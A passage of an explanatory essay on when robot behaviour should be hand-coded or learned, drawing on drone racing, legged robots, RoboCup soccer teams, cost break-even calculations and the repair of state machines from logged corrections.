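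The task was to fly through a series of gates in the shortest time. Trajectory Tracking calculates the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then follows it moment by moment. Contouring Control starts from a simpler path and calculates during the flight how fast to move along it. The learned policy is a small neural network trained in simulation for a few minutes. At each step, its reward was the distance gained towards the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. It also received a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing.

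All three methods relied on the same simple equations of motion. Song and colleagues tested them on a simulated drone that followed these equations, on a simulated drone with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. Each simulated test used 50 starting positions and included a delay of 40 ms. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful flights.

| Method | Simple simulation | Realistic simulation | Real drone |
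|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Tracking | 4.92 s, 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Contouring Control | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.54 s, 50% |
| Learned policy | 5.14 s, 100% | 5.26 s, 100% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Optimal control was faster than learning as long as the model was nearly right, although it crashed more often. Once the model was wrong, learning was faster and crashed less often.

Song and colleagues then investigated why learning had done better. They first trained a network on the same objective as Trajectory Tracking, staying close to the precalculated flight. It followed that flight less accurately than the optimal controller did, so the learning algorithm was not the better optimiser. Both performed badly under realistic aerodynamics. The researchers next used the same algorithm, without randomising the simulator, to train one network to follow the precalculated flight and another to make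 progress through the gates. Only the network trained to make progress coped with the realistic drone. They concluded that learning had done better because it could optimise a better objective. When a planned flight becomes impossible, a drone that has to follow it will still try to return to it, but one that has to reach the next gate can take another route.

The recursion suggests another reason why the precalculated flight did so badly at this task. The fastest flight uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for corrections, so the controller cannot keep L below 1. The real Trajectory Tracking drone crashed immediately after launch. Song and colleagues mention that Foehn and colleagues had earlier flown such a plan with a lower limit on thrust, and that every flight succeeded but a lap took 6.12 s. Losing less than a second per lap for that reliability would probably be well worthwhile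 for a delivery drone, but it would lose a race.

### Later results on drones

If the objective was at fault, a better one should help optimal control too. *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the same track. The older form of Contouring Control only penalised the drone for straying from its path, more heavily near the gates. *MPCC++* replaced this penalty with a tunnel through the gates. The drone should stay inside the tunnel but could choose any line within it. *MPCC++* also set the controller's eight weights with an automatic search over simulated laps.

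On the real drone, the older controller with the same automatic tuning took 5.67 s and completed 59.3% of its flights. With the tunnel, the time fell to 5.41 s and every flight succeeded. Adding a correction for aerodynamic forces, fitted to real flight data, reduced the time to 5.38 s. The learned policy took 5.35 s, but both times varied by more than a tenth of a second, so the difference between them means little.

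The result supports the 2023 explanation but weakens the idea that optimal control is inherently limited in this task. The success rates are less conclusive because Krinner and colleagues averaged over ten flights, and ten flights without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of about one in four. Their proof that the drone always has a safe way forward applies to a tunnel with hard walls, but the version they flew used soft walls, which permit small violations. They also acknowledge that their method took considerable engineering effort compared with learning, including work on delays and on a solver that sometimes failed to find an answer in time.

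In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) found that researchers comparing learned and hand-written drone controllers had often treated the two unequally. These researchers trained the learned policy on the test task with a carefully designed reward, but tuned the hand-written controller by feel, sometimes while the drone was only hovering. Some also gave only the learned policy information about where the path would go next.

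Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences for a drone with a fixed arm, whose tip had to follow a moving target. When they used the same reward to train the network and to tune the hand-written controller's eight numbers, most of the advantage of learning disappeared. The learned policy recovered faster after a disturbance, which made it better for agile tasks, but the hand-written controller followed the target more closely once it had settled and was better for slow tasks. In 2019, Fabisch and colleagues had found almost no publications in which learning lost to another method, and suspected a bias in the literature.

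The more recent *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It keeps a hand-derived physics model, with some numbers measured on the real drone, and lets the controller improve from its own laps. After a successful lap, the program stores each state the drone passed through and the total penalty the controller's objective assigned to the rest of the lap. On the next lap, each short plan has to end near states from which the drone has already finished safely.

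On a real drone, this improved the lap time of the most aggressively tuned MPCC++ controller by 6.05%. Zhao and colleagues also report improvements of up to 60.85%, but a gain that large mostly reflects how slow the starting controller was. They did not show that their method beats the best learned policy, since the 6.05% gain is over another model-based controller.

### What a good model leaves open

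As with the cart's table, the drone's policy can be trained without physical practice because the equations are known. An engineer with a good model therefore still has to decide whether to calculate the policy or have an algorithm learn it, and what the robot should optimise. Calculation can also be too slow even with a good model. The fastest flight through the gates takes hours to calculate, which is no use if someone moves a gate between races.

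Hand-coding is better when the task leaves enough margin in speed, force or accuracy for simple corrections to make up for what the model omits. The drone results suggest that this margin matters more than the quality of the equations. Near the machine's limits, even the successful model-based teams fitted something to data, whether a few weights, an aerodynamic correction or a record of earlier laps.

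A model-based controller may also be easier to change later. Zhao and colleagues report that learned racing policies often need retraining for a new track. Krinner and colleagues could widen or narrow their tunnel between test flights without retuning, which let them trade speed for safety directly.

An engineer can easily test how predictable her robot is by giving it the same commands ten times from the same starting point and marking where it ends up. If the marks lie close together but in the wrong place, the robot is nearly deterministic and her model is wrong, which she may be able to fix by changing one number. If the marks are scattered, she needs to add sensing and correction or make the surroundings more regular. She should run the test at full working speed, because some disturbances appear only then. On the racing drone, for instance, the battery voltage drops sharply during the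 fastest parts of the flight, and the thrust drops with it.

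## A simple robot with a single task

Hand-coding is also usually thought to suit a robot that is simple and has only one behaviour to produce. These conditions are separate. A welding arm may have six joints and repeat a single motion all day, while a floor cleaner with two driven wheels may need a dozen modes. The number of joints and sensors is a poor guide to how hard a behaviour is to write. The number of different things the robot must do is a better guide, although a well-organised program can keep them manageable.

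### Why counting states misleads

Suppose a program divides the position of each joint into 10 levels and its velocity into another 10. One joint then has 10 × 10 = 10² states. Two joints have 10² × 10² = 10⁴, because each state of one can occur with any state of the other, and an arm with seven joints has 10¹⁴. At ten new states per second, the arm would need more than 300,000 years to visit them all. If each joint has five possible pushes, as the cart does, the program also has 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations of pushes to try in every state. Fabisch and colleagues mention a four-legged robot with two arms, built by 2016, that had 61 degrees of freedom. Counted the same way, it has 10¹²² states.

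With this many states, a learning algorithm can't store a separate value for each one. The number of states matters little for hand-coding, because one formula covers them all. If an engineer gives each of the seven joints its own version of the cart's policy, u = −kx − cv, she has to choose 14 numbers, k and c for each joint, no matter how finely the positions are divided. The joints also disturb one another, as when a swinging forearm pulls on the shoulder, but she can calculate those forces from the arm's known lengths and masses.

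The number of states is just as misleading for a learning algorithm that uses a neural network instead of a table. *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control* (Thrun, 1994) describes Xavier, a mobile robot whose sonar, laser and camera supplied 46 numbers at each step. Dividing each number into ten levels would give 10⁴⁶ states. Every three seconds Xavier chose one of seven actions. It received a reward only for stopping in front of a marker, and a penalty for losing sight of the marker. Xavier needed less than ten minutes of driving to learn to reach the marker, because a network responds similarly to similar readings and so does not need training on each one separately.

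Xavier had help from a hand-written routine that kept it from hitting things, and from other networks that had already learned to predict what each action would do. Those networks learned from a set of examples that grew to 3,000, or about two and a half hours of driving at three seconds per action. Even without their predictions, Xavier learned to find a fixed marker in fewer than 24 practice runs, compared with fewer than 19 with them.

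A programmer also can't write a sensible rule for every pixel of a camera image, since even a small colour image of 240 by 240 pixels contains 172,800 numbers. She needs a way to reduce the image to a few meaningful quantities, such as the distance and direction of a ball. The rule itself may then be short. Fabisch and colleagues give the example of a fielder running to catch a high ball, who can watch the ball and adjust her speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. She reaches the right place without estimating the ball's distance, its spin or the wind. A robot's designer can therefore learn more by asking whether a few measurable quantities determine the right action than by counting the robot's sensors.

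### Coordinating many joints

Extra joints don't necessarily make hand-coding much harder, mainly because the robot's geometry is known. For example, a programmer can use that geometry to compute the Jacobian, the matrix that relates joint speeds to the hand's speed.

Take an arm that moves in a vertical plane and has two links, each 0.5 m long. Let θ₁ be the angle between the first link and the horizontal, and θ₂ the angle by which the second link turns away from the first. The hand is then at

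x = 0.5·cos θ₁ + 0.5·cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = 0.5·sin θ₁ + 0.5·sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Differentiating these two lines gives the hand's velocity in terms of the joint speeds ω₁ and ω₂:

x′ = −[0.5·sin θ₁ + 0.5·sin(θ₁ + θ₂)]·ω₁ − 0.5·sin(θ₁ + θ₂)·ω₂

y′ = [0.5·cos θ₁ + 0.5·cos(θ₁ + θ₂)]·ω₁ + 0.5·cos(θ₁ + θ₂)·ω₂

The four factors that multiply ω₁ and ω₂ are the entries of the Jacobian. Each column describes how the hand moves when only one joint turns.

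When the first link is horizontal and the second points straight up, the equations shrink to x′ = −0.5ω₁ − 0.5ω₂ and y′ = 0.5ω₁. To raise the hand at 10 cm/s without any sideways drift, the program solves them and gets ω₁ = 0.2 and ω₂ = −0.2 radians per second. It recalculates the matrix as the angles change, so the hand keeps moving in a straight line. (The method breaks down when the arm is nearly at full stretch, where some movements would require enormous joint speeds.)

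An arm with seven joints needs a larger matrix. Its hand can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so the Jacobian has 6 × 7 = 42 entries, all calculated from the arm's dimensions and joint angles. An eighth joint would add six entries but multiply the number of states by 100.

Seven joints are also one more than the six the hand needs, so the elbow can swing while the hand stays where it is. A robot with legs and two arms has far more of this freedom, which whole-body control uses to pursue several aims at once, in order of priority. Suppose the engineer of the two-link arm gives first priority to keeping the hand at its present height. In the pose above, y′ = 0.5ω₁ must then be zero, so the shoulder has to stay still. If her second aim is to move the hand to the right at 10 cm/s, the controller can turn the elbow alone, at ω₂ = −0.2. If her second aim is instead to raise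 the elbow, the controller doesn't raise it, because that would require turning the shoulder. On a humanoid, the first priority might be to keep the body's centre of mass over the feet, and the second to move a hand.

In 2019, Fabisch and colleagues called whole-body control the method of choice for a robot that has to walk, handle objects and keep its balance at the same time. Machine learning was then poor at coordinating behaviours. They added that weighting and ranking the robot's aims so that it solves the task is difficult manual work. The engineer's work therefore grows with the number of aims that can conflict. She also corrects the robot by changing these weights and ranks. If it stumbles whenever it reaches for something, she can rank balance above reaching. A conflict between two aims of similar weight that appears in only a few poses will be harder to correct.

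### How legged robots came to learn

Legs are harder to program than an arm bolted to a table because the robot's contact with the ground keeps changing. A biped can have either foot, both or neither on the ground, which makes four combinations, and a four-legged robot has sixteen. Each combination changes the forces available to the robot, and a planner has to decide when to switch from one to another. According to Fabisch and colleagues, Kuindersma's group reported in 2016 that planning a simple jump took 1.5 or 10 minutes.

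As early as 1997, Kirchner used a version of Q-learning to teach a six-legged robot with 16 degrees of freedom to walk in stages. It first learned to lift, swing and lower single legs, then to combine these movements into forward motion, and finally to walk towards a light. But the most impressive machines of the 2010s relied on models. By 2018, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, could run over rough ground and do a backflip. Fabisch and colleagues found no mention of learned control in the company's few publications, although many people assumed that Atlas had learned these feats. Kuindersma's published work on Atlas used optimisation. Learned walking on real two-legged robots had mostly stayed in the laboratory.

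This has changed. Boston Dynamics announced in February 2025 that it would work with the Robotics and AI Institute on reinforcement learning for Atlas. In August 2025, the company and the Toyota Research Institute showed Atlas stepping and handling objects, with a single learned network controlling both.

Robot soccer is better documented because the teams publish their methods. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Hong, 2025) describes the model-based system behind ARTEMIS, the humanoid that won the adult-size competition at RoboCup, the main international tournament, in 2024. The 2025 champions, Tsinghua University's team Hephaestus, used a learned controller for chasing and kicking the ball. By 2026, B-Human, a team from Bremen, was using reinforcement learning for walking, kicking and standing up after a fall (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, *B-Human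 '26*, 2026).

Simulation probably explains much of the shift. Goldberg argues in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that simulated experience works well for robots that fly or walk but is notoriously unreliable for robots that handle objects. As with the peg at the edge of its hole, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The Tsinghua controller fits Goldberg's claim about walking robots. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained it entirely in simulation and then ran it on grass, soil, asphalt and rubber without further training.

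A humanoid may therefore learn to walk more easily than a simple gripper learns to insert a plug, although the humanoid has many more joints. Degrees of freedom are about equally poor predictors of how hard a behaviour is to learn and how hard it is to hand-code. The quality of the available model matters more for both, since a robot that learns in simulation also needs a model.

### From one behaviour to thirty

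The number of behaviours affects a programmer more directly. Suppose a soccer robot can stand, walk, search for the ball, kick, and get up after a fall. It has to choose which foot to stand on when it goes from walking to kicking, and recover its balance when it goes from kicking to walking. Each direction is a separate transition, so n behaviours have n(n − 1) possible transitions. The soccer robot has 20, and a robot with thirty behaviours has 870. If each transition takes half an hour to program, 20 transitions take ten hours and 870 take nearly eleven weeks of full-time work.

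She can avoid writing most of these transitions. If every behaviour starts and ends in the same standing pose, thirty behaviours need only 60 transitions, one into and one out of each. Alternatively, she can sort the behaviours into six groups of five and write transitions within each group and between whole groups, for a total of 6 × 20 + 6 × 5 = 150. Hierarchical state machines use the second method.

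Standing still between behaviours takes time, however, and in a match an opponent may get to the ball first. Wang and colleagues trained one policy to search for the ball, chase it and kick it, with no boundaries between these phases. As the robot approached the ball, it took shorter and faster steps to place its feet for the kick. It needed up to 64% less time to kick than a rule-based program. The researchers chose that baseline themselves, and 64% was the largest difference they measured, but the result shows that a robot may lose time when a programmer divides a continuous movement into separate behaviours.

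### The four bottlenecks of hand-built models

More behaviours also require more knowledge of the world. In 1994, Thrun listed three obstacles, which he called bottlenecks, to designing a multi-purpose robot's controller by hand. Thrun and Mitchell listed four in *Lifelong Robot Learning* (1995). Fabisch and colleagues re-examined those four in 2019 and applied them to state machines and fixed motions as well as to planners, because even a scripted motion contains its programmer's assumptions about the world.

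The knowledge bottleneck is that a person has to supply the facts. Thrun points out that some are easy to get, such as the lengths of the robot's links, and others are hard to get, such as the quirks of its sensors. Some do not exist yet when the designer is working, such as the layout of the customer's building or the job the customer will want done.

The engineering bottleneck is the time it takes to turn those facts into code. Thrun expected hand-coding to become a dominant part of the cost of a robot as machines and their surroundings grew more complex. In 2019, Fabisch and colleagues still found it difficult to model fluids, soft objects and granular materials realistically. Coding agents may now be reducing the time needed by writing some of the code.

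Even with a complete model, a computer may take too long to find the right action, as it did for Atlas's jumps. This is the tractability bottleneck. The precision bottleneck is the difficulty of then carrying out the plan accurately enough for it to work. Fabisch and colleagues expected this second bottleneck to matter more as robots become more flexible, since a springy arm does not stop exactly where the program sends it.

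All four problems are mild for a robot with one job. The designer knows the job in advance, writes only one model, can run a computer overnight to produce a single plan, and can measure how accurately the robot follows it. The problems become severe when the robot has many jobs in places the designer has never seen.

Learning has similar obstacles, as Fabisch and colleagues acknowledge. An algorithm may need an intractable amount of experience rather than calculation, and a policy trained in simulation can fail on the real robot. Thrun wrote that learning a single isolated task from scratch takes too many examples for slow robot hardware, and he proposed that robots carry knowledge over from one task to the next. His argument for learning therefore assumes that the robot has many related tasks, and a robot with only one has no other task to draw on.

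### Fixed, variational and generalist

Few jobs are either perfectly repetitive or completely open-ended. *GaP* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) divides robot work into three classes. One is fixed automation, where every cycle is the same. Its example is a robot that takes identical boxes from one spot on a conveyor belt and stacks them in a set pattern on a pallet.

In variational automation, the robot, workspace and goal stay the same, but the objects and their positions vary. The boxes now differ in size, arrive at different angles and have to fit tightly into a different arrangement on each pallet. The designer knows the range of possible boxes but not which one comes next.

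In generalist robotics, one robot performs many tasks in different surroundings. Chen and colleagues use household examples, such as folding laundry and putting groceries in a refrigerator. A factory equivalent would be a robot that follows spoken instructions to stack boxes, sweep the floor and clear a jam in a machine it has never seen.

Chen and colleagues think that fixed automation may not require any learning. People set it up with classical engineering, and years of repetition justify their effort. They also report that general-purpose robots struggle to reach the reliability industry needs. Variational automation lies between the two and takes even more human effort to set up than fixed automation.

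Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VABAR*, measured what added variation does to programs written by people. They simulated six industrial and medical tasks at two levels of difficulty, with 30 different arrangements at each level. For every task, a person composed a program from a library of ready-made skills for seeing, grasping and moving. Four of the tasks give an idea of the range:

| Task | Easier version | Success | Harder version | Success |
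|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gear meshing | two gears | 100% | three gears | 90% |
| Tool hanging | one tool, known holder position | 86.7% | several tools and holders, varied positions | 81.7% |
| Tool sorting | separate tools | 47.1% | cluttered tools | 33.7% |
| Cable insertion | fixed port, cable nearly aligned | 86.7% | varied port position, cable less well aligned | 30% |

Performance fell only slightly when the robot had to repeat a reliable step on more gears or tools. It fell sharply for the USB-C cable, which does not go in if it is slightly misaligned, and even further in a second simulator, from 97.5% to 17.5%. At the harder level, the robot could still locate the port, and nearly all the failures came from the motion. How much variation a hand-written program can handle therefore depends on how much accuracy the task requires, as it did for the arm whose errors accumulated from move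 to move.

These programs are partly learned, because several of the skills they call contain learned vision. They are also first attempts at a new benchmark, and no factory would accept a sorter that fails half the time on separate tools. The drop between the two levels is therefore more informative than either level alone.

A program can also fail in a much simpler way when objects vary. Robohub describes a mobile robot whose scripted controller was good at picking up white objects. Its settings might no longer be best for objects of other colours and shapes, and somebody would have to retune it. A learned controller that kept training while it worked eventually collected objects faster than the script.

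Package sorting is a commercial example of variational automation. Goldberg reports that machines from Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, have sorted more than 100 million real packages over four years. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Ambi combines learning with conventional engineering. Goldberg recommends this combination for the next few years, although he expects purely learned systems to outperform it eventually. He has a commercial interest in that advice. He also co-wrote both papers on variational automation, so the three sources are not independent judgements that learning is most useful for this middle class of tasks.

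### When learning pays for itself

A simple calculation shows why variety favours learning. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that hand-coding takes 40 hours for each variant of a task, while a learning system takes 1,000 hours to set up and then 5 hours per variant for new demonstrations and checks. For n variants, the costs are

hand-coding: 40n hours

learning: 1,000 + 5n hours

The two methods take equal time when 35n = 1,000, or n ≈ 28.6. With 28 variants, hand-coding takes 1,120 hours and learning takes 1,140. With 29, hand-coding takes 1,160 hours and learning takes 1,145, so learning takes less time from the 29th variant on. For a single variant, learning would take 1,005 hours, compared with 40 for hand-coding.

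The result is sensitive to each assumption:

| Change to the example | Learning is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| None | 29th variant |
| Better tools cut hand-coding to 10 hours per variant | 201st variant |
| Each learned variant needs 20 more hours of testing | 67th variant |
| An existing trained model cuts the setup to 200 hours | 6th variant |

Two of these changes are happening at once. Coding agents reduce the work of writing programs, and published models and training code reduce the work of getting started with learning. B-Human, for example, has released the code it used to train its robots to walk and kick. So nobody can say in general which way the break-even point is moving.

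Variants are also easy to miscount. The engineer should count only the cases that need different rules. If a factory packs boxes in 500 sizes and the robot measures each box's width w, one line of code can place the next box at a distance w from the last, so all 500 sizes count as one variant. A crushed box or a bag needs a different rule, so it is a second variant even if it holds the same product. If the engineer cannot list the variants in advance, the formula for hand-coding doesn't apply, because she will keep discovering new ones after the robot is in use.

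### Why hand-written programs won at robot soccer

Playing soccer is very different from doing a single repetitive task. Each robot has to find the ball, work out its own position on the field, cooperate with teammates and deal with opponents, all without human control. Yet Fabisch and colleagues found in 2019 that hand-written behaviour had been the state of the art in robot soccer for about two decades, which suggests that learning isn't always preferable when a robot needs many behaviours.

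The evidence comes from the Standard Platform League, in which every team used the same small humanoid and so competed mainly on software. Only three teams won it between 2009 and 2017. B-Human wrote its robots' behaviour as hierarchical state machines in a purpose-built language, and rUNSWift wrote its robots' behaviour by hand in Python. UT Austin Villa published less, but the report released with its code suggests the same approach. Nao-Team HTWK won in 2018 with a program that calculated the best positions for players away from the ball, but this calculation covered only part of the game.

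One reason was the robots' limited computing power. Röfer, a member of B-Human, explained in 2018 that the need to react in real time often ruled out planning. A state machine only has to check a few conditions before it picks the next action. Learning to play a whole match would also have damaged the robots, since a robot that falls thousands of times while it practises needs new parts. Fabisch and colleagues suspect that researchers avoided training real robots in complex skills mainly because robots break too easily.

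The robots' behaviour is also easier to program because the rules, the field and the players' roles are known in advance, and people already have words for what a defender should do. A programmer can divide the game into a few decisions and improve each one after watching a match. In 2022, for example, B-Human changed what happens when a player chases the ball. The player used to lose its place in the formation to a teammate. Now it keeps its place, so the players spread out more and passing becomes useful.

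### What the winners use now

The champions of 2025 and 2026 still write many of these decisions by hand, but their robots have learned how to move. The team Hephaestus used the learned controller of Wang and colleagues as one module in a larger system, where a behaviour tree (a branching set of conditions and actions) controlled when it ran. With this system, the team won the RoboCup adult-size league and the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11.

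A vision program finds the ball and the field lines in the camera images 25 times a second. The policy uses the ball's position, the direction of the goal and the robot's own joint readings to set new joint positions 50 times a second. During training, a simulated vision system made realistic mistakes, so the policy learned to combine recent observations instead of relying only on the latest one. Combining them cut the typical error in the ball's position during the last second before a kick from 34 cm to 19 cm. The real robot was tested ten times at each ball position. It never fell, and it scored about 80% to 90% of the time when the ball was near the goal and 60% to 70% of the time from harder positions further back.

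Hephaestus won again in 2026, beating China Agricultural University's Shanhai team 6–2 in the final. Yang (2026) reports in *Chinese team successfully defends RoboCup Humanoid title* that teams used to put much of their effort into building robots and making them walk. Many of the top teams now buy a ready-made humanoid and concentrate on vision, decisions and teamwork.

Hasselbring and colleagues describe B-Human's 2026 program in more detail. The team won every soccer competition it entered that year in the middle size class, and at RoboCup it scored 73 goals and conceded 3 in eight matches. It moved to a much larger robot but kept the overall structure of its old program, which has well over 100 components. It replaced the hand-written movements with learned ones and trained a new network to detect the ball and the other robots. Each player's skills are still a state machine written in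 the team's own language, and people configure the tactics.

A tactic is a list of named positions on the field. Tactic 112 has one defender, one midfielder and two forwards. The robots switch tactics when the ball has been on one side of a boundary for long enough or when the number of available players changes. Each robot evaluates these conditions for itself and votes, and the majority decides.

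Each robot then works out which robot should take which position. The program first makes the longest walk as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. Suppose robot A is 1 m from the left position and 5 m from the right one, while robot B is 6 m from the left and 9 m from the right. The program sends A right and B left, so neither robot walks more than 6 m. Sending A left and B right would reduce the total distance from 11 m to 10 m, but B would have to walk 9 m and the team would be ready later.

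With six field players, a computer can check all 6! = 720 assignments. In 2026, B-Human also played demonstration matches with eleven robots a side. Ten field players have 3,628,800 possible assignments, and checking them took about 150 ms on a desktop computer, which is too slow for a program that has to decide 60 times a second. This is Thrun's tractability bottleneck, and the team overcame it without learning.

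The solution was to sort the distances and replace them with powers of two. In the example, 1, 5, 6 and 9 m become 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each number is now larger than all the smaller ones together, so the assignment with the lowest total also keeps the longest walk as short as possible. The walks of 5 and 6 m now total 2 + 4 = 6, which is less than the 1 + 8 = 9 for the walks of 1 and 9 m. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, finds the lowest total without checking every assignment. It was about 7,000 times faster and took well under a millisecond.

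B-Human's results show that a task with many behaviours can still suit hand-coding at the level where people can name the situations and say what the robot should do in each. They do not prove that B-Human's division between learned movement and hand-written tactics is the best one. The team had already been winning for years, and it changed its robot at the same time as its software. It also never played an opponent whose learned tactics were as good as B-Human's hand-written ones.

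The two levels also require different corrections. If the robots fall back to a defensive tactic too late, a developer can move the boundary that triggers the switch and watch the effect in the next match. If they lose their balance while kicking, she has to change the training, produce a new network and check that it can still perform the kicks that used to work.

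## Reading, checking and correcting a hand-written behaviour

A developer who wants to move the boundary between two soccer tactics must first find it in the program. She usually can, because hand-written behaviour is interpretable. But engineers use "interpretable" to mean several abilities, and hard-coding provides only some of them.

### Four meanings of interpretability

The developer may be able to work out from the text of the rule what the robot will do in any situation. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, call such a policy simulatable, because a person can carry out the computation herself. Whether a policy is simulatable depends on its size as well as its type. A very deep decision tree, which picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, is not simulatable, but a neural network with only a few units may be.

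Tracing a single action back to the condition that caused it is easier than reading the whole behaviour. A tree with 20 levels of tests has more than a million possible endings, too many for anyone to read, but each action depends on only 20 tests. The developer must still understand what each test measures. Glanois and colleagues call a policy decomposable if a person can understand all its inputs, parameters and calculations, so a simple formula with obscure inputs does not qualify.

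To prove a property, she has to show that it holds in every situation, including those nobody has tested. For the cart with the policy u = −kx − cv, she can use the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², which is the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the imaginary spring. Its rate of change is

dE/dt = v·(−kx − cv) + kxv = −cv²

This is never positive, so E never rises above its starting value. A cart that starts at rest 1 m from the mark can therefore never be more than 1 m away from it, whatever its mass. With k = 8 and m = 2, it can never exceed 2 m/s. Without friction its actual top speed is about 0.74 m/s, well below this limit. The proof assumes that the track is level, the sensors are accurate and the motor delivers the force the formula specifies.

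Whether people can predict a robot by watching it has little to do with its code, which most observers never see. People credit even a Roomba with intricate plans. Hard-coding therefore mainly helps those who can read the program. They can understand a short policy and trace its actions, and if they also have a model of the dynamics, they can often prove things about the policy.

### The correction cycle

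*Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) illustrates a fault in a state machine with a simplified soccer robot. The robot's four states are Start, GoTo (drive to the ball), Kick and End. The developer sees that the robot drives up to the ball and then stays in GoTo when it should kick.

Next she looks for the state and condition that produced the fault. The robot has logged its state and sensor readings at every time step, so she can look up step 5, where it should have switched to Kick. The switch requires four conditions:

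| Condition | Value at step 5 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming error below 3.6° | 3° | yes |
| Distance to the ball below 80 | 50 | yes |
| Sideways distance below 80 × sin 30° = 40 | 40 | no |
| More than 2 time units since the last kick | 3 | yes |

The sideways distance is exactly 40, but it has to be below 40. She can raise the maximum distance from 80 to 80.5, which raises the sideways limit to 40.25, and the robot will kick. Or she can widen the 30° viewing angle slightly, which leaves the maximum distance unchanged.

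She then reruns old tests, because a looser limit could make the robot kick too early in other situations. She can quickly apply the new condition to old logs to see which decisions would change. But the logs don't record what would have happened after a changed decision, so she also needs a simulator or trials on the field.

A correction like this affects only the conditions that use the edited number, and it takes effect on the next run. Because the same readings in the same state always give the same decision, she can reproduce the fault as often as she needs to.

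A general-purpose learned policy lacks this locality, because one set of weights produces all its behaviours. In *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models of Robot Behavior*, Sheidlower, Aronson and Short (2024) warn that a user's feedback on one task could change what the robot does in an unrelated one. They propose a model that generates a separate small network for each task, so that a user can retrain one without changing the others. On 64 simple grid-world tasks, a single generated network earned an average reward of 0.77 out of 1. The experiment did not measure how much interference the separate networks prevented, and users still could not read them.

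The main limit on this cycle is that someone has to read the code. A warehouse worker or a nurse may notice the fault first but can only report it. Even a programmer who can easily say what the robot should have done may struggle to find the numbers that make it do so. Holtz and colleagues gave an expert half an hour with the code and simulator of a fuller version of the soccer robot, which had 12 adjustable numbers, and the robot's success rate rose from 42% to 44%.

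### Repair from a few corrections

Their method leaves the diagnosis to the person and automates the search for the numbers. She marks a step in the log where the robot was in the wrong state and names the right one. The program then puts the logged readings into the conditions, so that only the adjustable numbers remain unknown. For the simplified robot this leaves

3° < 3.6° + δ₁

50 < 80 + δ₂

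40 < (80 + δ₂) × 0.5

5 > 2 + (2 + δ₃)

where each δ is a change to one number. A solver, a program that finds numbers to satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then minimises

|δ₁| + |δ₂| + |δ₃| + w

Here w is 0 if the changes satisfy the correction and a fixed penalty H if they do not. With H = 1, the solver returns δ₂ = 0.5 and no other changes. Each correction has its own penalty, so the solver can leave one unsatisfied if it contradicts the others or would require a very large change. The solver cannot adjust the viewing angle, because the angle is inside a sine, which this kind of solver cannot handle.

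The 2018 paper tested three state machines. A longer version, *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020), added a fourth. Each row of the table comes from at least 5,000 simulated tests.

| Behaviour | Adjustable numbers | Corrections | Success before | After 30 minutes of expert tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer attacker | 12 | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
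| Deflecting a pass | 5 | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Docking with a charger | 9 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overtaking slower cars | 5 | 2 | 50.4% | 71.4% | 86.1% |

An exhaustive search over six of the attacker's numbers also reached 89%, but it took 1,300 hours of processor time, compared with 10 milliseconds for the repair.

With its settings from simulation, the attacker succeeded in about a quarter of 90 trials on a real robot. Three corrections raised this to 73%, and two more to about 86%. The attacker that the team had tuned extensively for RoboCup 2017 succeeded in about 76%. It had extra states for situations that never came up in these trials, so the comparison favours the simpler attacker. Half an hour is also a short time for expert tuning. Neither limitation affects the improvement measured on the real robot.

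Two or three corrections are not always enough. Holtz and colleagues also tried to repair an attacker that kicked too early. This is harder because the robot kicked before the right moment, so the log contains no example of it. One correction, an instruction not to kick at that point, changed the success rate only from 78.5% to 78.6%. They then simulated the robot driving on until a good moment to kick, which produced 26 instructions to wait and one to kick, but the success rate was 78.3%. It rose to 82.6% when they added 20 earlier kicks that the repaired robot still had to make. These kicks served the same purpose as old tests, except that the solver used them while choosing the new numbers. Telling the solver which condition to adjust worked about as well, at 82.4%.

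Like the cart that estimated its own mass, the repaired robot no longer runs on purely hand-written behaviour, but the developer can undo any new number that looks wrong. The method assumes the state machine already has all the states it needs, because changing the numbers cannot add a missing one, such as a state for handling a ball stuck against a wall.

### Programming by the people who use the robot

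End-user programming gives people who are not programmers a simpler way to edit a robot's behaviour, such as rearranging a diagram or choosing from a menu of ready-made actions. A warehouse worker could change "if the bin is full, wait" to "if the bin is full, go to the next bin" without calling the manufacturer. But users can express only what the editor's designer has allowed for.

The states also need names that the user understands. *A Behavioral State Vocabulary in Sony ERS-111 R-CODE* (Tucker, 2026) analysed 54 diagrams of the sample scripts for one of Sony's AIBO robot dogs. The diagrams' 292 states had only 47 different names, and the four most common, which included "Sense / Decide" and "Synchronize", accounted for 60% of the states. A user who had learned a few names could therefore find her way around most of the diagrams. Some of this regularity may come from Tucker's own labelling,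 because he replaced the numbers that some states still had with descriptive names, changing "State 1011" to "Reset Sample Count", for instance. Such renaming helps a user see what she would be changing without altering the program itself.

### Where reading the code stops helping

Suppose a robot runs three state machines at once, for its head, arms and legs, with 12 states in each. The developer has only 36 states to read, but the robot can be in any of 12³ = 1,728 combinations. She can still trace a fault, because the log shows which combination occurred, but she is unlikely to have considered every combination beforehand.

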